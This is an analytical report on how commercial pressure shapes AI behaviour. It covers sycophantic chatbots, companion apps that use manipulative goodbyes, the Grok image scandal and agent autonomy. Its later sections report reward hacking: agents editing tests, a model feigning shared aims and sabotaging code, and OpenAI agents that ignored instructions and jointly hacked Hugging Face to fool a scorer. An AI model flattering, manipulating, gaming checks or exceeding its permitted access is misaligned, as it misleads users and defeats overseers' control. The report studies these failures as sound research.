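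El and Zou found more harmful content in nine of the ten measurements they report as averages over three checks. The results depended on the audience. When they replaced the biographies with simple demographic profiles, deceptive marketing and populist language still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average. They compared the trained models only with the originals, so some of the change could come from further training of any kind rather than from the competition.

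Simulated audiences have other weaknesses as evidence about people. A language model playing a customer may prefer writing that resembles its own. Real customers know things that aren't in the message and can punish a seller who makes things up, as El and Zou acknowledge. When they showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, the trained model won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly its rate in the simulation. This suggests that the simulated customers had similar tastes to real people, but the test didn't measure whether real customers would buy again after receiving a product that didn't match its description.

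### What flattery does to people

The best evidence from human subjects comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. This seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

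Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

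| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Each number is the effect of the sycophantic reply relative to the other reply. The live chat is closest to ordinary use and shows the smallest effects, but it still lowered people's willingness to make amends by half a point, which is a lot for one conversation. Changing the warmth of the style made no significant difference, and neither did telling people whether a human or an AI had written the reply. A lab could therefore make its chatbot sound less warm without solving the problem.

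Participants preferred the chatbot that affected them this way. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covers two of the three experiments. In both, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A lab that chose between these two chatbots based on ratings or return visits would choose the sycophantic one.

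These experiments recorded what people intended to do just after a conversation, not whether they later apologised. Every participant also received advice, so the gap may partly reflect critical replies making people doubt themselves, not only flattering replies making them more certain.

In an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), as summarised by the Korean blog Prism Agenda, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies and felt they had learned more. The popular model had about the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that commercial chatbots already lean toward agreeing with users.

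Flattery may also leave users' factual mistakes uncorrected. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two chatbots that helped novices with problem-solving tasks, and the less sycophantic one changed more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. The statistical test treats 576 answers as independent, but each person seems to have given many of them, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

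### Do people like what helps them?

OpenAI defends its use of ratings by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible, since users notice when code doesn't run or the chatbot misreads a question, and a lab that ignored them would repeat those mistakes. An OpenAI spokeswoman made a similar argument about return visits, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks them because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

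Users also helped to end the HH episode by complaining as soon as OpenAI released the update. One mocked it by asking about a café that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot said the idea "has potential". No regulator or court was involved. The complaints show that people don't always prefer flattery.

But people can only complain about flattery they notice. HH's flattery was crude enough to be funny, while GG's was subtler, and GG remained the default. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was more objective, so the most effective flattery may sound like a fair assessment.

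Negative ratings can also mislead. In the booking simulation, the user gave a thumbs-down to the chatbot that admitted something had gone wrong. A lab could reduce the risk by having staff investigate low ratings to find faults, without rewarding the model directly for high ones. This would cost more than training directly on the ratings, and it would lose some of the useful information in a thumbs-up.

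Warning users might help too, though probably not enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly logical users who talk to a chatbot that tends to confirm their beliefs. Simulated users who know the chatbot might be sycophantic end up with a firm false belief much less often, but some still do, and real people reason less carefully than these simulated users.

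### How far profit explains GPT-4o

There is fairly strong evidence that expected growth influenced the launch. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI chose HH despite its testers' doubts, partly because of how users had responded. The Journal also reported that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. If so, popularity was a large part of what the company gained from this method.

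The link to revenue is less direct. ChatGPT had no advertising then, so return visits mattered mainly for subscriptions and for showing growth to investors. Nobody has produced a document showing that OpenAI accepted sycophancy to make money. The staff who chose to train on user ratings may have believed it would improve the chatbot, and they had few other signals for questions of taste or personal advice.

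OpenAI had safer options. It could have kept the previous version for a few more weeks, removed the new reward signal, or changed the system prompt before the launch instead of three days after it. It could also have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. None of these steps would have taken the chatbot away from its users. They would probably have caused some delay and perhaps lowered the rate of return visits.

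It is harder to say how much harm the update did. The experiments show that sycophantic advice can shift people's judgment, but they didn't test HH, which was the default for only a few days. Over a longer period, the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, and some families have sued. These cases show how serious the danger can be, but people in crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell.

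OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate dates from after the release of GPT-5 and has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many of these people ChatGPT made worse.

OpenAI understood the general risk well before April 2025. A researcher had warned about sycophantic models in 2021, OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy, and in March 2025 Altman had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But OpenAI had not measured how sycophantic HH was, partly because it hadn't built a test for it. The April launch looks more like a failure to check for a known danger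 than a decision to accept a specific harm.

OpenAI already knew the risks of training chatbots on user approval when it set a goal in October 2025 of increasing daily users by 5%, after its safer model had failed to win people over. As The New York Times describes the memo announcing the goal, OpenAI did not call for a more flattering chatbot, and daily use could also rise because the answers had improved.

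## Companion chatbots and sexual content as growth products

Companion apps sell the kind of attachment that some people formed to GPT-4o, where it was a by-product of an assistant OpenAI sold for many purposes. Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar services offer a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and they earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that all three bring in more money when people use an app for longer. The apps also lose many users over time, so their developers have good reason to look for ways to keep them.

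### What makes a chatbot a companion

A companion chatbot has a persona, usually with a name, a voice and a personality. People open an ordinary assistant for a task, such as fixing a spreadsheet, but they can open a companion because they are bored or can't sleep. On Character.AI, users write personas and publish them for others to talk to. PolyBuzz, a competitor, advertises more than 20 million characters, so a user who tires of one can switch to another without leaving the app.

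A chatbot's memory lets each conversation continue the last, which also makes the app harder to leave. When Character.AI's future came into doubt in October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* quoted users advising each other to save their chats, and described one person who had about two years of them. Users can download the text, but they may not be able to carry on the relationship with another company's chatbot.

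The third ingredient is affection. De Freitas and his co-authors cite earlier research in which people told humanlike agents more about themselves, trusted them more and were more likely to do what they suggested. A companion that claims to have missed its user gives her a reason to return that doesn't depend on the quality of its answers. However, Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers, released in August 2026, is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. He calls the teen version an admission that OpenAI could do the same for adults. The teen version shows that the change is feasible, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI limited it to teenagers.

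Some developers instruct their chatbots to show affection. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime character, as a companion within its chatbot Grok. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes instructions from the website's source code. xAI told Ani to be possessive and to "expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It told another companion to throw in a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

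### Saying goodbye

A companion chatbot can also try to stop people from leaving. De Freitas and his co-authors first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since they could just close the app. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it rose above half in some of the longest conversations. The most involved users are therefore the most likely to tell an app they are about to leave.

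To see how the apps respond, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion, after which the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the authors judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Among the five ordinary companion apps, 37.4% of replies were:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
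| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers chose Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, as a contrast. The 37% figure excludes it, and including it lowers the share to 31%. The abstract describes the 37% as a share of "1,200 real farewells", but no real users were involved in these tests of real apps.

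In an experiment on whether such replies keep users chatting, 1,161 paid participants talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

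| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise at the user leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
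| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

De Freitas et al. report a 14-fold rise in engagement as their largest effect. The multiple is so large because people in the neutral group hardly stayed at all. The most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer. People stayed because the hint made them curious or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

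The hint matters most for the commercial incentive because it kept people longest without making them keener to quit. A developer who compared these replies in an A/B test would choose the hint and receive few complaints. The more possessive replies have a drawback that would appear later, if the developer measured for long enough.

However, these participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A third experiment found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes, but nobody in the study had talked to the same companion for months.

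The audit also can't show that the developers intended the clingy replies. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and some of the clinging may have come about because a user wrote the character as a jealous boyfriend. xAI's written instructions to Ani are much better evidence of intent. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well. PolyBuzz and Talkie carry ads and had the highest rates, but Chai also carries ads and had the lowest rate of the five.

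### Do companions help lonely people?

Companion chatbots seem to reduce loneliness, at least for a while. Earlier research that De Freitas and his co-authors cite found this effect, largely because people felt heard. As part of that research, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. This is a real benefit for people who may have few other ways to feel less lonely.

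A week is too short to tell whether people who rely on a companion chatbot end up seeing their friends less. The developer's long-term interest is also unclear. Users pay for relief from loneliness, so the developer gains by providing it, but it may lose them if they then find company elsewhere. The loneliness result doesn't establish which effect is larger.

Most evidence of harm concerns particular groups and moments. De Freitas et al. cite a study in which a small percentage of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often responded inadequately or in ways that could make the crisis worse. An average over all users would hide these cases, as it hid the vulnerable 2% in the simulated therapy conversations of Williams et al.

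When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted as if they were grieving. If a developer adds such a feature to attract customers, removing it later, though safer, may upset the people who have come to depend on it.

### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas of the goodbye study) left Google and founded Character.AI, whose site opened in 2022. In 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and hired both men back. Character.AI continued with about 70 employees and switched from developing its own models to using open-source ones.

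According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in February 2025. That summer it was earning about $30 million a year, mostly from a $9.99 monthly subscription, and had also begun to sell advertising. At full price, that revenue would come from at most 250,000 subscribers, or a little over 1% of users. Such a business depends on the minority who care enough about their characters to pay for extras such as voice calls.

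Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot and killed himself in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. The companies settled her case in January 2026 and agreed to settle with other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

Kentucky's attorney general sued the same month, with many of the allegations blacked out, and filed the full version in October. The Indian Express, carrying a Reuters report, describes chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves or take their own lives. Kentucky claims the company designed its products to entice children and put engagement before their wellbeing. The state says at least some of the users in its examples were children, but it isn't clear who produced the conversations or how.

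Character.AI did not immediately comment on the full complaint, though it had said before that it puts users' safety first. A Google spokesman said Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Neither Kentucky's allegations nor Garcia's have led to a finding.

Character.AI had a safer option, which it took in 2025 when it barred under-18s from talking to its chatbots after years of letting them in. The ban meant giving up users, since more than 2.1 million of its roughly 21 million US accounts were registered to minors. The company could have limited its companions to adults from the start, and the results for Flourish suggest that a companion app doesn't need to plead with people to stay.

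The company knew of serious complaints well before the ban. Garcia sued in 2024, and in March 2025, according to Kentucky, a user emailed the help centre about a chatbot that had told them to throw themselves off a bridge. The company also assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. It is less clear what the company knew before Setzer's death.

The case for a profit motive is weaker than the lawsuits suggest. A company whose only product is companionship expected to earn money from it, but no public document shows that managers rejected a specific protection because it would have reduced use. Perhaps the managers acted too slowly, or there were too few of them. A trial might have produced records showing which explanation was correct.

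Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. In early December it agreed to sell the platform to a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, for just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. A Disney affiliate would pay another $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Both deals still needed court approval.

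The sale of Character.AI's platform includes users' chat histories, the memory that made its companions hard to leave. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected because many of those conversations concern sex, self-harm or suicide, and the company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information for money. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports their complaint that the draft contract didn't bind the buyer to earlier privacy promises. Character.AI replied that it was selling a working service, not data, and that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts.

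### Meta and the New Mexico case

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers companion characters inside apps that billions of people already use. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico had filed in court in its lawsuit against the company over harm to children. According to the state, Meta's safety staff objected to companions that could hold romantic or sexual conversations with minors, and its leadership rejected parental controls. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading picture.

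In March, a jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026), and set a penalty of $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that he also limited how Meta's chatbots may interact with children. Meta said it would appeal.

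The findings concern what Meta concealed about sexual exploitation and mental health on its platforms. The reported verdict addresses Meta's conduct toward children in general and doesn't single out chatbots, and the order to restrict them isn't a finding that they had harmed anyone. The evidence about companion chatbots is one side's selection of messages, which Meta disputes.

If New Mexico is reading the messages correctly, Meta does badly on two parts of the test. Its staff had warned it of the danger, and parental controls were a modest safeguard that would have left the product available to everyone else. Harm is harder to establish, because an objection from staff shows only that they expected it.

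New Mexico's lawyers told the jury that Meta "puts profits over safety", and Mark Zuckerberg denied in a recorded deposition that the company tries to make its products addictive. For the chatbots, profit is the hardest part of the lawyers' claim to show. Meta earns almost all its money from advertising, so companions that kept teenagers on Instagram could increase revenue indirectly, but public accounts of the case give no revenue figure for them. Leaders who reject parental controls may be protecting growth, or they may want to launch sooner or think the controls unnecessary. The $942 million total equals less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit.

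### Grok and photographs of real people

The alleged victims in the Character.AI and Meta cases had used the products, but many of Grok's alleged victims had never used it. Musk's social network X gave Grok a public account, and in December 2025 xAI added image editing, so anyone on X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then asked the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

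In the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of these images, checked a selection by eye, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women.

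The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had once sued, reached a higher figure for a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That rate implies about 3 million sexualised images among the 4.6 million from those eleven days. The group's count included images of men and children, and of people in underwear or swimwear, which explains part of the difference.

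Its sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 in total. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could add further error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes them as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. The estimate doesn't support that wording, because the group's definition of a sexualised image was broader than the legal one. Even at the lowest of these figures, this is the largest and clearest harm of the four cases, and it fell mainly on people who weren't part of the transaction.

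xAI could easily have chosen a safer option. Its larger competitors place strict limits on editing pictures of real people. X adopted a similar rule in mid-January, when it stopped its Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing. At that point the rule did not cover Grok's own app and website.

Safety teams at X had also repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. A post complaining that Grok undressed women had drawn more than 27 million views as early as June 2025. For most of that year, xAI's own safety team had two or three members. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors, that Grok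 refuses illegal requests, and that the company fixes the fault at once if someone tricks Grok.

There is good evidence that xAI wanted growth from sexual content in general. Two people told the Post that Musk repeatedly promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", in meetings. Staff who had once skipped sexual material began to label it for training. Two former employees said sexual content made up more than half of Grok's traffic, according to the Korean newspaper Herald Business, which was summarising a report by The Information. The figure is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but it is consistent with Ani's source code and the change in training.

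The motive for the undressing tool is less certain. Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December, and X's head of product announced record engagement, though he didn't mention the images. Those gains came after the tool's release, so they don't show what xAI expected from it, and worldwide news coverage would have brought in some curious visitors. Musk has marketed Grok from the beginning as cruder and less restrained than its competitors, so he may have wanted fewer restrictions for their own sake as well as for the users they attracted.

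On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and critics accused it of charging for abuse. The limit considerably reduced the number of images, so it probably lowered use of X in the short term. Some people who wanted the tool back may have subscribed, but nobody has published a figure. About a week later X barred everyone, including paying users, from asking its Grok account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing, so the earlier limit is weak evidence that X planned to earn money from these images.

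Regulators opened investigations quickly but were slow to reach decisions. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and began a formal investigation within days. By its October 2026 update, it had finished gathering evidence but had not reached even a provisional view. The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December, just after an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect.

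Regulatory pressure had some effect even without a ruling. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped people in the UK from making or viewing pornography in the Grok app. It had also barred companions such as Ani from sexually explicit conversation there, so the company can evidently offer companions without sexual content when a regulator gives it a reason to.

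### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI came close to selling sexual content but held back. In October 2025, the same month it set the goal of 5% more daily users, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. He promised it for December, but OpenAI later moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that some executives objected, including Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president for product policy. OpenAI later dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies. The company says her dismissal was unrelated to her opposition.

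OpenAI delayed the feature again in March 2026 and shelved it indefinitely later that month. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Staff worried about unhealthy attachment and about minors getting past the age checks. Investors thought the feature offered the business little gain for the risk. OpenAI had also trained its models to avoid these conversations, which was a technical obstacle. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

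The feature never launched, so it harmed no one, and OpenAI took the safer option by waiting. The company knew the risks from its staff and from lawsuits over users' suicides. It is unclear what OpenAI hoped to earn from the feature. The timing of the announcement is consistent with a search for growth, but no public document connects the two, and Altman presented the plan as treating adults like adults.

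Money seems to have played a larger part in OpenAI's retreat from erotica. The company was moving staff and chips toward business customers and closed its video app, Sora, in the same week. It had business contracts and a stock-market listing ahead, and erotica carried a large risk of scandal for a small gain. xAI had fewer business customers to lose and was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so erotica looked more attractive to it.

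## Agents that act on their own and automate AI research

Businesses will pay well for AI that can finish a job. A chatbot can explain to an accountant how to reconcile two sets of books, while an agent can open both, find and correct the discrepancies, and email the result to the client. The agent replaces more paid labour, but it can also do more damage because nobody approves each step before the agent takes it.

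### Why autonomy sells

Suppose a job takes an employee ten hours and costs her employer $600. An agent could do the job alone, but 4% of the time it would make a mistake costing $5,000, an average of $200 per job. Two hours of checking would catch every such mistake. These figures are invented and leave out the price of the AI.

| How the employer gets the job done | Employee's time | Saving per job |
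| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot advises her | 7 hours | $180 |
| An agent works and she checks it | 2 hours | $480 |
| An agent works unchecked and the employer pays for mistakes | None | $400 |
| An agent works unchecked and other people pay for mistakes | None | $600 |

An employer who pays for the agent's mistakes will keep the check. If the mistakes cost somebody else money, such as a stranger whose data the agent exposes, the employer saves another $120 by dropping the check. The lab can share in that gain by charging more for an agent that customers don't supervise. But the employer can get $300 of the agent's possible $420 advantage over the chatbot with the check in place, so most of the commercial value doesn't depend on removing supervision.

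In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) made the economic argument before such products were widespread. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if people tell it what to achieve but not how, if it affects the world without a person in between, if it pursues a measurable goal, and if it plans over a long period. For example, a search engine leaves a researcher to choose, read and summarise papers, while a more agentic system would write the whole literature review when given a topic.

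A company that deploys AI agents that act on their own would probably earn more than its competitors, for two reasons. The agents need less human time, so they do the work more cheaply. They can also find methods that people would have missed, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did when it beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that seemed to make no sense. This second advantage also makes the agents harder to supervise, because a customer can't rule out in advance a method that nobody has thought of.

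The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made a similar prediction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) about highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their own situation. He expected strong incentives to build them because they would be useful. He also gave two reasons that would apply even to a laboratory with no customers: the best available training methods might lead developers toward such systems, and planning might emerge in any sufficiently sophisticated AI, whether or not its developers wanted it.

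### An AI that answers but doesn't act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that competition between labs and between countries selects for more autonomous systems. If customers buy whichever system needs the least help, labs that sell more independent agents will grow and the others will copy them or shrink, even if no lab prefers autonomy for its own sake.

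Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" as an alternative. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. An agent developing a drug might order chemicals, run tests and change its plan as results came in. A Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that a compound works and explain its reasoning, and a person would decide what to do next.

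The Scientist AI could also supervise agents by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm, and software would block any action above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution. However, the guarantee is exact only with unlimited compute, and a real system would have to approximate it.

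One objection is that customers would find a Scientist AI less useful, because somebody has to carry out what it recommends. In the $600 example, it would be closer to the chatbot than to the agent. The disadvantage should be smaller in scientific research, where the right answer may be worth far more than the hours saved. It is larger in routine office work, where most of the value lies in getting the work done.

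The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it how to reach a goal, follow its answer, report the result and ask again. Software could repeat these steps without the user. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that preventing it would take technical guardrails, security and law. A company that owned a Scientist AI would have a commercial reason to convert it, because the agent would sell for more. The proposal offers a way to get many of the benefits of AI without agents, but it doesn't remove the incentive to build them. The researchers hope that countries would find it easier to agree on limits if they could get those benefits safely.

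In 2025 the Scientist AI was a research plan, so a lab could not have chosen it over an agent it was about to sell. Developers could already use the paper's more modest measures, such as restricting an agent to one subject, limiting its actions, or having it plan only a short way ahead.

### How automatic scoring can teach cheating

Labs train agents with reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program. People can't grade millions of attempts that each run to hundreds of steps, so another program scores them, for instance by running tests on the finished code. This program usually scores only the result. If the agent changes the tests instead of fixing the bug, it may receive a full score, and training then makes it more likely to do so again.

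This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from a decade earlier, in which an agent kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. Long tasks on real computers have many more steps at which an agent can find a shortcut.

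Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose that an agent scores 1 whenever the scorer accepts its answer, that an attempt to fool the scorer works with probability q, and that an honest report of failure scores r. On an impossible task, cheating pays better whenever:

q > r

Most scorers give no reward for an honest failure (r = 0), so even a cheat that rarely works is worth trying. If the lab sets r at 0.3, a cheat that works one time in five scores worse on average than admitting failure. But an agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard but possible task would then also score better by giving up. The lab can avoid this only if it knows which tasks are impossible, and finding out takes staff time. A lab that sells agents also has a commercial reason to discourage quitting, since customers want agents that persevere.

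OpenAI saw agents cheat in increasingly elaborate ways during one of its training runs. One agent, told to recreate a software package, got hold of the original through a flaw in its testing environment, submitted a copy and received a high reward. OpenAI says training reinforced this kind of behaviour. It now plans to use more scorers that take into account how an agent did a task and reward it for recognising when a task is broken.

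Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) suggests that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also become misaligned in other ways. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on such tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew it could exploit. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

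When the researchers tested the model for other kinds of misconduct, they found that it had become more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend that it shared its developers' aims, though nobody had rewarded it for either. When it worked as a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code, including the code for the study itself. Standard safety training on chat-style conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent, so a lab that tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

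Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third, the model still cheated but no longer generalised to worse behaviour, perhaps because it no longer learned to associate cheating with misconduct. Changing an instruction takes little effort, so a lab could use this remedy and still sell coding agents.

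The researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and chose tasks where it would work. The experiment therefore shows that cheating can lead to other misconduct. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, or that a profit motive caused the flaws in the tasks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. Each agent was given a program with a known weakness and had to exploit that weakness to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had left out many of the protections that its customers' systems have, to find out what the models could do.

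The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

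Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI realised this on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

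Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Many could already produce the secret code without using the permitted route to break in. They had read that the scorer might also check which route they had used, so they looked for a way to fool it. The motive had at first seemed to be simple cheating, and Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver, but it agrees that most agents already had the correct code.

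The attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check which route an agent had used, so the code alone would have been enough.

The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from reasoning they wrote down as they worked. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, far too little time to read everything, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to search and summarise the material. The copies made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that some had misled them. They also could not question the main model. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential material from the report.

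### A faulty test or commercial pressure

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route. This is higher than 22%, but both figures could be correct if models had previously obtained some codes by a forbidden route and OpenAI's scorer had accepted them.

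The design of the test also contributed to the problem and largely explains why the trouble started there. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing time to run for days, and agents stuck on impossible tasks had a lot of time to try other things.

The agents ignored clear instructions to use only the permitted route. In their written reasoning, agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Some declined to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in. OpenAI attributes this partly to training that had rewarded cheating. It also believes that training agents to work in teams had taught some of them to cooperate when they were supposed to work alone.

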